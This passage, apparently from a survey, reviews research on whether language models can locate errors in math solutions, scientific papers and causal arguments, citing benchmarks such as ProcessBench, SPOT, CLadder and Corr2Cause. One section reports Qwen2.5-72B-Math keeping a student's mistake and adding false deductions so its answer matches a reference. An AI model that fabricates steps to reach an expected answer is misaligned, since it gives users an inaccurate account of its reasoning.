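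Another approach is to use problems without a short final answer. About 78.5% of the Hard2Verify solutions answer open-ended questions, such as requests for a proof, so a checker can't just compare final answers. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a model trained to score individual steps, had an F1 of 78.3 on ProcessBench but only 37.3 on Hard2Verify. The drop would make sense if the model had relied on final answers. Models of this type learn to estimate whether a step could still lead to the right answer. Pandit and colleagues point out that this is not the same as whether the step is correct.

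The fall could have other causes, though. The Hard2Verify problems are harder, stronger models wrote the solutions, and the annotators required fuller justification. A fairer comparison would use problems of equal difficulty, some with short answers and some without.

### What happens when the checker has the answer?

If failing to solve a problem is what keeps a model from finding the error, a reference solution should remove the obstacle. Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025), in *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, tested this on two sets of faulty solutions. One contains 1,002 student solutions to grade-school word problems, and the other 2,077 solutions to more advanced problems. Six models looked for the first error under three conditions:

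- with only the problem and the student's solution
- with a reference solution as well
- with a corrected version of the student's solution, which the model had first written with the help of the reference.

The table shows how often four of the models named the right step in the grade-school set. Random guessing gives 18.3%.

| Model | No help | Reference solution | Corrected student solution |
|---|---|---|---|
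| Llama3-70B | 42.5% | 49.5% | 61.3% |
| Llama3.1-405B | 49.9% | 62.4% | 64.8% |
| GPT-4o | 54.5% | 63.6% | 64.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Math | 45.0% | 30.4% | 19.1% |

The reference helped most models, but even GPT-4o still missed more than a third of the errors. On the advanced problems, which were harder, GPT-4o scored 39.3% without help, 43.7% with the reference and 49.4% with the corrected solution. Random guessing would give 9.5%.

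Inability to solve the problems can't explain most of these failures. Llama3.1-405B solves almost 97% of the problems in GSM8K, the source of the grade-school set, yet without help it located only half of the errors. Srivatsa and colleagues also found only a weak link between whether a model could solve a particular problem and whether it could locate the error in a student's attempt.

This only seems to conflict with the finding by Lu and colleagues, in the last section, that better solvers are better checkers. They compared different models and asked them only whether an answer was right. A model can judge that by re-solving the problem, but re-solving is not enough to locate an error.

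A reference solution may also be hard to compare with the student's work. In one example, the reference takes three steps, while the student takes six and introduces an unknown *x*. No intermediate values match until the student's fourth step. The corrected version keeps the student's method and changes only what is necessary, so the two texts line up and finding the error becomes closer to a consistency check. The gain shows that models compare aligned texts better than they compare different derivations, but it doesn't necessarily mean that they trace the steps any better.

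Qwen2.5-72B-Math did worse with help. When it wrote the corrected version, it often kept the student's first mistake and added false deductions to make the final answer match the reference. In one case, it gave several contradictory values for *x*, though it could do the same step correctly when solving the problem by itself.

Every solution in this study contained an error, so the results can't show how often the models would have reported errors in correct ones. Most of the models date from 2024, and newer ones may need less help. The reference condition would still be useful in tests of current models, because it separates failure to solve the problem from failure to locate the error.

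### Where an error starts and where it shows

Srivatsa and colleagues noticed that when a student had misunderstood the question, models that guessed wrong tended to name a step later than the first wrong one. Calculation errors showed no such tendency. A misunderstanding can look harmless until its consequences appear, as in an invented solution to this puzzle: Anna is twice as old as Ben, and in five years their ages will add up to 40. How old is Ben?

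1. If Ben is *b* years old, Anna is 2*b*, and their ages add up to 3*b*.
2. The sum will be 40 in five years, so it is 35 now.
3. So 3*b* = 35, and Ben is about 11.7.
4. Anna is about 23.3.
5. In five years, they will be about 16.7 and 28.3, which add up to 45.

Step 5 is the exposure step because it contradicts the puzzle's sum of 40, but its arithmetic is correct. The origin is step 2, which gives the present sum as 35. The correct sum is 30, because both people age by five years. With that correction carried forward, Ben is 10 and Anna is 20. In five years they will be 15 and 25, which add up to 40 as the puzzle requires.

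A forward checker tests whether each step follows from the problem and the earlier steps. If it misses an error in step 2, it may accept steps 3 and 4 and then report step 5 as the first error. Wang and colleagues designed a procedure called PRO to avoid this. PRO also checks whether each step supports the next one, and examines more closely the places where the two checks disagree. It then lists suspect steps, rewrites each one, and tests whether the repair removes the inconsistency. It chooses the step that best explains the failure.

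One medical example concerns a ten-year-old boy with diabetes. Step 2 of the reasoning commits to a cause without support. Steps 3 and 4 describe plausible genetic and immune factors, and step 5 mentions "furosemide-producing beta cells", although beta cells produce insulin and furosemide is a drug. A forward checker called GoV flagged step 5, where the false statement is obvious, while PRO flagged step 2. A model can recognise the false statement by recall alone, but to trace it to step 2, the model must work out how the later steps depend on that one.

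Wang and colleagues also used an arithmetic task, Number Triangle Summation, in which larger problems require deeper reasoning. They planted errors in half of the solutions and had Llama-3.3-70B check the solutions with both methods.

| Problem size | GoV | PRO |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.4% | 98.4% |
| 4 | 90.6% | 94.1% |
| 6 | 72.3% | 79.8% |
| 8 | 46.6% | 56.5% |

Both methods got much worse as the problems grew, and PRO's advantage increased. Wang and colleagues attribute the advantage to the greater distance between where an error starts and where it shows up. But larger problems also have more steps on which a checker can raise a false alarm, so scores may have fallen partly for that reason and not only because checkers blamed the wrong step for a real error.

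PRO's gains on written solutions were also uneven. On ProcessBench, it raised the localisation accuracy of the weaker model, Qwen2.5-32B, from 46% with a single reading of the whole solution to 68%. DeepSeek-V3.2 located 80.7% of the errors with either method, and PRO helped only by reducing false alarms. On the medical chains, DeepSeek-V3.2 located slightly fewer errors with PRO than with a single reading. A more capable model may already use later steps as evidence when it reads the whole text at once.

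An error may also never reach the final answer. Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningFlow*, mapped how the steps in 1,260 chains of thought depend on one another. They used another language model to judge whether steps in the mathematics and science chains were correct. In the reasoning models' chains, the wrong steps divided as follows:

| What happened to the wrong step | Share |
|---|---|
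| No answer depended on it | 79.6% |
| It led to a wrong final answer | 14.4% |
| It fed into an answer that was nevertheless right | 6.0% |

Most of the unused errors lay on paths that the model had abandoned. This complicates tests on long chains of thought such as DeltaBench, because correctly flagging a mistake that the model later dropped is of little use to someone who wants to know whether the answer is sound. An error in a finished proof usually matters more, since each step is supposed to support the conclusion. The percentages also depend on the judge, which can miss errors or flag sound steps, although the researchers checked samples of its work by hand.

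### Checking one's own work

Huang and colleagues found in 2023 that models often failed to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and sometimes changed right answers to wrong ones. Tyen and colleagues suggest that the main obstacle was finding the error, because models tested on BIG-Bench Mistake could fix an error once told its location.

Models also seem to be worse at checking their own work than at checking another model's. In the DeltaBench study, He and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 scored 36% lower on its own chains of thought than on those of other reasoning models. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and QwQ-32B-Preview also did worse on their own work. This could be because a model that misapplies a rule while solving a problem may misapply it again while checking. The effect could be larger because reasoning models check themselves as they write, so the errors left in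 their chains are often ones they have already failed to notice.

Self-checking is still better than chance. In *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) used it in training. After a failed attempt, the model identifies the first wrong step in its own solution and restarts from just before it. Models trained this way did better on a range of reasoning tests than models that restarted from a random step. New attempts succeeded nearly twice as often when the kept part of the solution was free of errors as when it contained one. However, the training procedure selects attempts already known to have failed, so the model doesn't have to decide whether there is an error.

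Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Verification Dilemma*, used GPT-5 to label the rechecks that four open models made unprompted in competition mathematics. About 85–95% only confirmed an earlier result. The researchers then built a system that skips a recheck if similar ones have rarely found errors. It shortened the output by up to 20.3% while maintaining accuracy, which means many of the rechecks were unnecessary.

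If 90% of a model's intermediate results are right, a perfect checker will confirm 90% of them, so the high rate of confirmation doesn't show that the models are poor at checking. To judge the rechecks, a tester would need to know their recall, which is the share of wrong results they catch.

Lee and colleagues looked instead at cases in which a model explicitly corrected an earlier step. Their judge rated 64% of the original steps and 84% of the replacements as correct. Corrections therefore improved the reasoning on average, although many of the replaced steps had already been right. The corrected versions led to a right final answer 20% of the time, compared with 5% for the originals. These figures cover only corrections that appear in the text. A later section discusses self-correction inside the network.

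An external checker that isn't a language model avoids the problem of shared blind spots. In *Catch It Where It Happens*, Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer (2026) connected three open models to a computer algebra program. While a model writes, the program picks out equations and calculates both sides, trying several values for any variables. If the sides differ, it stops the model, deletes everything after the faulty line, and adds a note such as "the line above is not correct", along with the two conflicting values. The model then has to repair the step itself.

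On 2,700 problems in symbolic mathematics, the program flagged an error in 22–72% of the wrong answers, depending on the model. Of these, 21–51% became correct when the program intervened. Some might have come out right on a second attempt anyway, since the models' answers varied from run to run. Accuracy on all flagged answers is a better measure, and it was 6–10 percentage points higher with intervention than without it. Across all problems, the number of wrong answers fell by 1.8–14.9%.

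For the largest model, Qwen3-30B, the program flagged more than half of all answers, but only 37.6% were wrong without intervention. At least 15 of every 100 answers therefore contained a flagged line but still reached the correct result. In some of these, the model may have recovered from a real error by itself. In others, the program may have flagged a correct line, because it checks each equation without taking the problem's assumptions into account.

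For the same reason, Elimelech and colleagues note that the program can't detect a misread question, an unsuitable strategy, or a correct calculation from a false premise. In the puzzle about Anna and Ben, it would accept 16.7 + 28.3 = 45. A checker has to read the words as well as the equations to see that this sum contradicts the puzzle and that the mistake began three steps earlier.

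## Do models catch numerical and mathematical errors in real documents?

The checkers in the last section received solutions with the steps written in order. Real documents rarely lay out calculations this way. The numbers for one calculation may appear in different tables, sections or units, so a checker has to work out which ones go together before it can recompute anything.

In an invented annual report, a table lists revenue as 48,600, in thousands of euros. The staff section lists 270 employees in January and 330 in December, and according to a footnote, all per-employee figures use the average of the two. The summary lists revenue per employee as €180,000. A checker that follows the footnote divides €48.6 million by the average of 300 employees and finds that the figure should be €162,000. A checker that overlooks the footnote may divide by 270, get €180,000, and approve the wrong figure.

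Trying every combination of numbers isn't practical. A paper with 200 numbers contains 19,900 pairs, most of them unrelated. A checker can therefore miss a real relation or assume a false one.

*When AI Co-Scientists Fail* describes a case in which OpenAI's o3 mistakenly reported a contradiction. A group of materials scientists gave the best acid concentration as 0.006–0.016 M (moles per litre) but used 0.2 M acid in their procedures. The lower figures describe the final mixture, and the higher one describes the acid before mixing. Diluting the acid by a factor of between 12.5 and 33 reconciles them, but the scientists never wrote out that calculation, and o3 compared the figures without deriving it.

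### A baseline from older models

Sakamoto, Sugawara and Aizawa (2025), in *Development of Numerical Error Detection Tasks*, made the task easier by asking models whether one particular number was wrong. They collected 5,000 passages from news headlines, scientific papers, Wikipedia, financial tweets and other sources, and made a faulty copy of each by changing one number. They also sorted the errors by the ability needed to detect them.

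| Type of error | Example | What the checker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Factual error | Spiders have 9 limbs | The correct fact |
| Type error | March 3.5 | Knowledge that dates are whole numbers |
| Anomaly | A film 2,000 hours long | A sense of the usual range |
| Error in numerical relationships | Two people split their profits 80% and 30% | A comparison or calculation within the passage |

A checker needs only retrieval for the first three types of error. Only the fourth requires it to relate numbers in the text to each other. People classified a sample of 1,500 errors and put about 13% in the fourth type. They judged nearly a third of the sample undetectable.

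The best model, a version of GPT-4 from January 2024, judged 73.8% of the numbers correctly. People judged 78.3% correctly on a smaller sample, and guessing would give 50%. Half of the numbers were wrong, so the published results also yield recall and false alarm rates:

| Checker | Recall | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 74% | 26% |
| People | 64% | 7% |

GPT-4 caught more errors than people did, but its overall score was lower because it flagged correct numbers almost four times as often. Models also detected errors in numerical relationships 6–12% less often than the other detectable types, while factual errors were the easiest for most models to detect. This pattern would be expected if models are better at retrieving facts than at calculating.

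Models have become much better at arithmetic since then, so the scores are useful mainly as a baseline. The test also required little tracing, since a checker needs only two steps to find that 80% and 30% add up to more than 100%. In a full paper, the checker would first have to find the two percentages.

### Errors that authors acknowledged

*When AI Co-Scientists Fail* describes SPOT, a test that uses 91 naturally occurring errors in 83 papers from 2024 onwards. Each error led to a correction or retraction, and the papers' own authors acknowledged it. A checker has to read an average of about 12,000 tokens and 18 images per paper.

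As the first section reported, o3 had the best recall on SPOT, at only 21.1%, and the best precision, at 6.1%. Those scores combine results on 37 errors in equations or proofs, 27 duplicated or manipulated figures, 18 mismatches between data in different places, and 9 errors of other kinds. When o3 had four attempts at each paper, it found 62.6% of the equation and proof errors but none of the figure duplications. Gemini 2.5 Pro found 36.4% of the equation and proof errors, and the four other models in that comparison found less than 5%.

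Even o3 could miss the central flaw in a proof. Two mathematicians withdrew a paper because of a gap in the arguments for two of its theorems. Both o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reported errors only in Section 3, the one part the gap didn't affect. There, o3 objected to how the mathematicians had stated a specialised result, the Eichler–Shimura isomorphism, but an expert found nothing wrong with the statement. The result rarely appears online in that context and can look different in common sources, so o3 may have compared the formula with a remembered version without working out that the two were equivalent.

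Later models do better. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) reports results on 29 equation and proof errors selected from SPOT's mathematics and computer science papers. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 55.2% of them in a single reading. The Paper Assistant Tool (PAT), which coordinates many runs of the same model, found 26 (89.7%).

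PAT first divides a paper into segments and gives more computation to the difficult ones. Reviewing agents then examine each segment with access to the whole paper, and another agent merges their reports and searches the web for signs of invented theorems or citations. Jayaram and colleagues explain that simply rereading the paper would be less useful. If each reading produces ten reports and has a 10% chance of including a critical error, a person would have to sort through about 100 reports from ten readings to find, on average, one critical error.

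The single reading did not catch a false claim in a paper on Banach spaces, but PAT constructed a counterexample that invalidated the main theorem. Building a counterexample is a form of re-derivation, because it requires working out what the claim implies in a particular case.

The improvement since 2025 is hard to measure. Jayaram and colleagues compare their results with the earlier 21.1%, but that score covers all of SPOT, including the duplicated figures. A closer comparison is o3's 62.6% on equations and proofs, although o3 had four attempts, faced a somewhat different set of errors, and had a stricter grader. Gemini 3.1 Pro is also newer than the SPOT papers, so its training data may have included some of their correction or withdrawal notices.

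Models could not have learned about errors in unpublished manuscripts from published corrections. Authors preparing submissions to two computer science conferences, STOC and ICML, tried earlier versions of PAT. In a survey, 11.6% of 124 STOC respondents and 35.4% of 733 ICML respondents said it had found significant errors in their theoretical results that took more than an hour to fix. However, PAT reviewed more than 4,700 submissions, so the respondents were a minority of its users, and people who got a striking result from PAT may have been more likely to reply.

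### An audit of published AI papers

Most published papers have no correction to test a checker against. Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, ran a GPT-5 checker on 2,500 papers from three leading AI venues and examined some of its reports by hand. One copy of the model looked for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas and calculations, and a second tried to remove false reports.

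The checker reported an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper, of which 54.0% concerned mathematics or formulas. To measure precision, the researchers reviewed all 316 reported mistakes from 60 papers and confirmed 263 (83.2%). They judged 86 of the confirmed mistakes serious enough to affect results or mislead readers. To measure recall, they planted 90 errors in copies of five of their own papers. The checker found 60.0% of these errors overall and 66.7% of the mathematical ones.

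If those rates applied to all 2,500 papers, the average paper would have about 3.9 real mistakes among its 4.66 reports, and about 6.5 in total. This estimate is rough because the 60 papers each had at least one report that the checker had marked as potentially serious, and because natural errors may be harder to find than planted ones.

Many of the real mistakes that GPT-5 found were not on any existing list of errors, so SPOT would have counted them as false alarms. Experts checked some of the unlisted mistakes that models from early 2025 reported and found that nearly all were not real mistakes, so this problem hardly affected those models.

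The confirmed reports include errors that can be found in several ways. One paper gave the size of a dataset as 30 million pairs, and the checker reported that the dataset contained about 0.3 million. The checker had no search tool, so it must have recalled the figure from its training. Another paper gave 500 optimisation steps in the text and 1,000 in a table, an error that can be found just by comparing the two.

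A third report concerned a 2021 theorem about a neural network that processes graphs, which are sets of points, called nodes, with arrows between some of them. The theorem stated that, under certain conditions, different graphs always produce different outputs. The network updates a number at each node, then pools the old and new numbers from the final nodes into one unordered collection. The proof assumed that two graphs with the same collection also had the same numbers at the same nodes. The checker objected that this doesn't follow, because the collection doesn't record which node each number came from.

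A human reviewer then disproved the theorem with two graphs, each with two unconnected nodes. The update swaps 0 with 1 and 2 with 3, which the theorem's conditions allow.

| Graph | Starting numbers | Updated numbers | Pooled collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 and 2 | 1 and 3 | 0, 1, 2, 3 |
| Second | 1 and 3 | 0 and 2 | 0, 1, 2, 3 |

The graphs are different, but the network gives them the same output. The checker had correctly located the faulty step. It is less clear whether it traced the argument or recognised a familiar gap in proofs about pooling, since the human reviewer supplied the counterexample.

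One false report does suggest retrieval. A paper used the letter *Z* for a list of probabilities and defined it precisely, but the checker reported that *Z* was not such a list. Bianchi and colleagues think it relied on the usual convention, in which *z* stands for something else. Other false reports came from errors in converting the papers to text. In one, the conversion dropped a square root sign, which made a correct formula wrong.

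Newer models seem to find more planted errors, though the tests differ. Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers for *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, and GPT-5.5 found 71 of them. Together, all the systems tested found 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information, leaving nothing incorrect in the text to recompute.

### Tracing errors through published proofs

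In *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, Castillo-Ramirez (2026) describes using AI to check a few dozen published mathematics papers. The AI flagged a mistake in five of them, and Castillo-Ramirez confirmed all five. But five is a very small sample, and a checker whose reports were right only 55% of the time would still get all five right about once in 20 tries. Castillo-Ramirez also doesn't know how many mistakes the AI missed in the other papers.

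One of the papers was Castillo-Ramirez's own, written with Ramón Ruiz-Medina and published in 2023. It concerns transformations that respect the symmetries of a set. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol reported that the proof of Theorem 17 incorrectly described the kernels of some transformations, meaning which elements each one sends to the same place.

An invented example shows how such a mistake can happen. Suppose the symmetry of the set {1, 2, 3, 4} swaps 1 with 2 and 3 with 4. A transformation that respects this symmetry, leaves 3 and 4 alone, and sends 1 to 3 must send 2 to 4, so its kernel groups 1 with 3 and 2 with 4. Another such transformation sends 1 to 4 and 2 to 3, so its kernel groups 1 with 4 and 2 with 3. If a proof omits the second possibility, its later steps can still follow correctly from the incomplete description.

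ChatGPT added that Theorem 17 still seemed to hold once the description was corrected. Re-solving alone would therefore have missed the mistake, and judging whether the theorem still held required following the correction through to it. Ruiz-Medina had noticed the same problem a few months earlier. Castillo-Ramirez mentions no published correction, so the model probably didn't recall one.

A flaw in a cryptography preprint gives a fuller view of the steps. Woodruff and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini*, describe how an internal Google model examined a proposal by Ziyi Guan and Eylon Yogev for a SNARG, a short proof that a computer can verify without exchanging messages with whoever produced it. Their method computes a digest of a longer proof, called a shadow, with the help of random numbers. Exposing the flaw takes four steps:

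1. The definition requires two valid proofs that agree on the part under inspection to have identical shadows, whatever the random numbers are.
2. The construction, in a later section, makes the shadows identical with high probability. For some unlucky random numbers, they may differ.
3. The argument for security relies on the stronger requirement in the definition, which the construction doesn't meet.
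4. An attacker could therefore look for unlucky random numbers and use them to make a false statement pass as proven.

A reader could easily accept the definition and the construction if they read each separately. High probability is often good enough in cryptography, so step 2 looks harmless until the reader sees what the security argument requires. The origin step is the construction, and the exposure step is the security argument that relies on it.

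The researchers told the model to write a review, criticise its own findings, revise them, and then repeat the self-criticism. Two cryptographers confirmed that the flaw it found in the proof was fatal to the main theorem, though they noted that the model had also raised less relevant issues. Guan and Yogev agreed and added a note about the gap to their preprint. The case shows that a model could trace an error across sections of a research paper, but not how often it would do so.

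### The sign error and computer-checked proofs

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an internal model, reporting progress on 372 mathematical problems. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two used.

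A wrong sign can undermine much of a proof because proofs often depend on terms cancelling. If a proof needs *x* + (−*x*) = 0 but the second term should be positive, the sum is 2*x*, and every later step that relies on zero is unjustified, even though those steps may still follow correctly from one another. When the error passes into another manuscript, a checker who reads only that manuscript may be unable to find it.

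The Chinese news report *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (金融界, 2026) says that OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, in some cases to repair proofs or correct statements. It doesn't identify who or what found the sign error, so the withdrawal can't be counted as a detection by a model. The withdrawal does show that an advanced model's work can contain such errors when it is released. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, told Retraction Watch that more errors would probably emerge.

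A computer-checked proof would have exposed a faulty step of this kind before publication. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes an earlier OpenAI release, from August 2026, of ten results, each with a proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A person or a model translates a theorem and its proof into Lean, and a small program then checks that every step follows from the axioms, definitions and earlier results.

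Lean would reject a step that relied on two terms cancelling if they didn't. It would also reject the cryptography proof, because nobody could prove that the construction met the definition as written. Lean checks the thousandth step as strictly as the first, so its reliability doesn't depend on the number of steps. A language model that checks each step with 98% accuracy is more likely to make a mistake somewhere as the proof gets longer. Unusual notation doesn't affect Lean's checks either, because they don't depend on whether a step looks familiar.

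Someone still has to check that the theorem in Lean means what the mathematician intended. For example, Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so 3 − 5 equals 0. If someone uses natural numbers to state that a company's revenue minus its costs is never negative, Lean will accept a proof even for companies that lose money. The proof is correct, but it doesn't show that a company avoided a loss. A reader should also check which axioms the proof uses, because an extra assumption could make the theorem much weaker than it appears.

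Translating a paper into Lean takes far more work than asking a language model to look for mistakes. Castillo-Ramirez considers translating every paper slow, expensive and, in most cases, unnecessary. A reported counterexample may take only minutes to verify, while certifying every proof in a paper could take weeks. But a paper may still contain mistakes even if a model finds none.

A formal proof can check the calculations in a document about the world, but not the figures they start from. In the budget from the first section, Lean could prove that 1,250, 980 and 1,470 add up to 3,700, but the proof would still hold if somebody had copied the 1,470 from the wrong invoice.

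## Do models catch errors in causal reasoning?

The hospital in the first section had the right numbers but drew the wrong causal conclusion. A reader needs to know what causes what in order to choose the right comparison, and the numbers alone don't show this.

The choice often depends on a third variable, such as a patient's age. *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2023) defines three roles this variable can have.

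| Role | Definition | Example | Hold it constant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounder | It affects both the supposed cause and the outcome | Fitter patients get surgery more often and also live longer | Yes |
| Mediator | The cause affects it, and it affects the outcome | A drug lowers blood pressure, which prevents strokes | Not when measuring the drug's whole effect |
| Collider | Both variables affect it | Talent and hard work both help people get into a college | No, because this can create a misleading link |

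Holding a variable constant means comparing only cases in which it has the same value. The collider is the least intuitive of the three. If a college admits people for either talent or hard work, an admitted student with little talent has usually worked hard. Among admitted students, the more talented tend to work less, even if talent and hard work are unrelated among applicants. A report that looks only at admitted students could wrongly conclude that talent makes people work less.

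To find the error in such a report, a checker has to work out which variables affect which, decide what role the third variable has, choose the appropriate comparison, and check its result against the report's conclusion.

### One table with two right answers

*Causal Probabilistic Programming via Magmadic Do-Notation* (2026) cites a famous 1986 study of kidney-stone surgery to explain how a confounder can mislead. The table shows how often two treatments succeeded.

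| Patients | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Small stones | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) |
| Large stones | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) |
| All | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

Treatment A did better on small stones and on large ones, yet B did better overall. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. It happened because large stones are harder to treat, and doctors used A for most of them. Stone size affected both the choice of treatment and the outcome, so it was a confounder.

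A fair comparison applies each treatment's success rates to the same mix of patients. Of all 700 patients, 51% had small stones and 49% had large ones, which gives:

A: 0.51 × 93.1% + 0.49 × 73.0% = 83.3%

B: 0.51 × 86.7% + 0.49 × 68.8% = 77.9%

So A was the better treatment, unless doctors' choices also depended on something else that affected success.

Suppose a different study had the same numbers, but doctors randomly assigned the 700 patients to A or B, both treatments took several months, and "small" and "large" described the stone one month after treatment began. By then, 270 of B's patients had small stones, compared with 87 of A's. Size is a mediator in this study, because the treatment affects it and it affects the outcome. Splitting the patients by size hides B's main benefit, shrinking stones. The overall comparison is therefore the right one, and B has the higher success rate,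 83% to A's 78%.

A model that relies on the famous case would split the patients by stone size and choose A both times, so it would accept the sentence "After adjusting for stone size, A is the better treatment" in both reports, although the sentence is wrong in the second. Recalculating the percentages wouldn't reveal the error, because they are all correct. The model has to identify when the doctors measured the stones and infer from that whether to adjust for stone size.

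### CLadder and its shortcuts

CLadder, a test that Zhijing Jin and others released in 2023, is meant to separate causal facts that a model recalls from those it derives. Each question states in words which variables affect which, gives some probabilities, and asks for a yes or no answer. *RE-IMAGINE* (2025) explains that a program calculates the right answer from the causal structure.

Vamosi (2025), in *CRAwDAD*, describes the 10,112 questions in detail. They cover three levels of difficulty:

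- 3,160 ask about associations, such as whether students who drink more coffee get higher scores.
- 3,160 ask about interventions, such as whether making students drink coffee would raise their scores.
- 3,792 ask about counterfactuals, such as whether a student who drank coffee would have scored lower without it.

Some questions agree with common sense. Others contradict it, for example by stating that ear shape affects tar in the lungs. A third group uses invented words, as in "zory affects gwet", so common sense doesn't help in answering them. A model that relies on remembered facts should do worse on the second and third groups, while one that reasons from the stated causal structure should do about equally well on all three.

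GPT-4 answered 70.4% of the questions correctly, and 62.1% of the counterfactual ones, where guessing would give 50%. Scores have since risen considerably. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.5 scored 94.1% on questions with invented words and 95.2% on questions that contradict common sense. On a newly generated set of questions, it scored 94.7% with reasoning and 81.4% without. Re-derivation would predict all of these results.

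However, Clarke and colleagues found that a checker can do well on CLadder without causal reasoning. They trained a random forest, a simple statistical method that combines many decision trees, on features such as a question's length, its first two probabilities and whether it contains the word "increase", and it scored 87%. For many questions about a treatment's effect, comparing the first two probabilities is enough to find the answer. In the collider questions, the answer to "does X affect Y?" is always no.

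The researchers then deleted the description of the causal structure, which should have made the questions unanswerable. The accuracy of five leading models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Even when the researchers deleted probabilities needed for the calculation, the models stayed 11 to 21 points above chance. On one question, removing the word "hard" from "hard-working" lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy over repeated attempts from 100% to about 0%.

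Clarke and colleagues think the models have probably learned CLadder's patterns from copies of it in their training data. A less damaging possibility is that most questions have the same answer under any plausible causal structure, so deleting the structure would lower scores only slightly, even for a model that normally uses it. A model may also be able to guess a missing structure from everyday variable names. Either way, a high score on CLadder is weak evidence that a model traces causes. Better evidence would come from questions whose answers change with the structure, as in the two kidney-stone studies.

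The same models scored between 48.6% and 52.2% on CounterBench, a separate test of counterfactual questions with abstract variable names. These scores may partly reflect the prompt or the scoring rather than a complete failure to generalise, because the prompt required a one-word answer and models as different as GPT-3.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol all scored close to 50%.

### Corr2Cause and renamed variables

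Corr2Cause, the test that Jin and colleagues introduced, uses letters instead of real-world variables. Each of its 207,972 items describes two to six variables, stating which ones correlate and which become independent when others are held constant. It then gives a causal claim, and the model has to say whether the claim follows. The items rule out hidden causes.

Suppose A and B each correlate with C but not with each other. If C caused both of them, or if the three formed a chain, A and B would correlate too. A and B must therefore both cause C, so the claim "A directly causes C" follows. Now suppose that A and B do correlate, but stop correlating when C is held constant. C could cause both of them, or the three could form a chain running from A to B or from B to A. The claim no longer follows, because it is true only if the chain runs from A to B.

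GPT-4 identified valid claims with an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 29.1, compared with 20.4 for random guessing. Models did far better after training on the dataset. The best, a version of RoBERTa-Large, reached 94.7.

Jin and colleagues then reversed the alphabet in the test items, so that A became Z and B became Y. RoBERTa-Large's F1 fell to 67.9, and GPT2-Large's fell from 94.3 to 32.0. Rewording the claims without changing their meaning lowered RoBERTa-Large's F1 more, to 55.5. Neither change affects the logic, so a model that derived its answers should have kept its score. These models had instead learned patterns tied to particular letters and phrases.

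*Prompting Strategies for Enabling Large Language Models to Infer Causation from Correlation* (2024) reports a more encouraging result from prompting models with a series of smaller questions instead of training them on the dataset. The questions follow the PC algorithm, a standard procedure for inferring causes from correlations. The algorithm links every pair of variables, removes the links between independent ones, identifies colliders, and then infers the direction of as many of the remaining links as it can.

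Renaming the variables in the prompts did not lower performance, and rewording the prompts lowered it only slightly. The models could therefore carry out a causal derivation when given the steps, but a model checking a paper would have to choose the steps itself.

### Do models only repeat causal statements?

Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Parrots*, argue that language models can't reason causally and only seem to. Text contains many statements of cause and effect, such as "smoking causes cancer". A model that learns which words go together can repeat such a statement without working out anything about smoking or cancer. Zečević and colleagues conjecture that models do this whenever they get a causal question right. If so, a model could reject the claim that cancer causes smoking, but it couldn't find a causal error on a subject nobody had written about.

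*CLEAR-3K* (2025) reports that models tend to assume one statement explains another when the two share vocabulary. Larger models were better at recognising real explanations but also made this mistake more often. In *Assessing LLM Reasoning Through Implicit Causal Chain Discovery in Climate Discourse* (2025), models gave fairly consistent judgments when the researchers switched between active and passive wording, but much less consistent ones when the researchers swapped cause and effect, which made the relation wrong. Writers usually mention causes before effects, so the models may have relied partly on word order.

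*Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (Du, Chen et al., 2025) tested whether models would follow a drink's brand name over data on its health effects. The researchers created one dataset in which the drink improved health and another in which it harmed health, and presented each under two names, "HealthPlus" and "UltraSugar". GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash judged HealthPlus beneficial and UltraSugar harmful regardless of the data. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged the drink beneficial in all four cases, so neither the name nor the data changed its answer.

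*Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (2026) argues that models can still gain real knowledge of causes from text, because patterns in scientific writing reflect causes that the writers understood. A checker needs such knowledge, for example that doctors choose treatments partly by stone size. But it can mislead the checker when a study departs from the usual pattern, as the second kidney-stone study does.

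Another reply is based on tests without real-world content, such as Corr2Cause. Models can't determine whether A causes C in these problems by recalling a fact, yet they can work through them when prompted with the right steps. The models did learn the PC algorithm from text, but re-derivation can use remembered methods, just as checking the drug trial used remembered arithmetic.

Researchers have also tried to make recall less useful. *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) introduced CausalProbe 2024, with questions based on articles published from January to April 2024. The models it tested were released before the articles were published, so they couldn't have memorised them, though a new article may describe a cause they already knew about. *CausalFlip* (2026) pairs questions that have similar wording but opposite answers, so a model that answers by matching wording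 will get one question in each pair wrong.

*EconCausal* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on real findings from economics and finance. The models were given the result of one study and asked to predict the result of a related study in a different setting. Their average accuracy was 74.8%, but a program that copied the first result would have scored 70.1%. When the two studies had different results, accuracy fell to 44.3%. In those cases, models did 11.5 percentage points better without seeing the first study.

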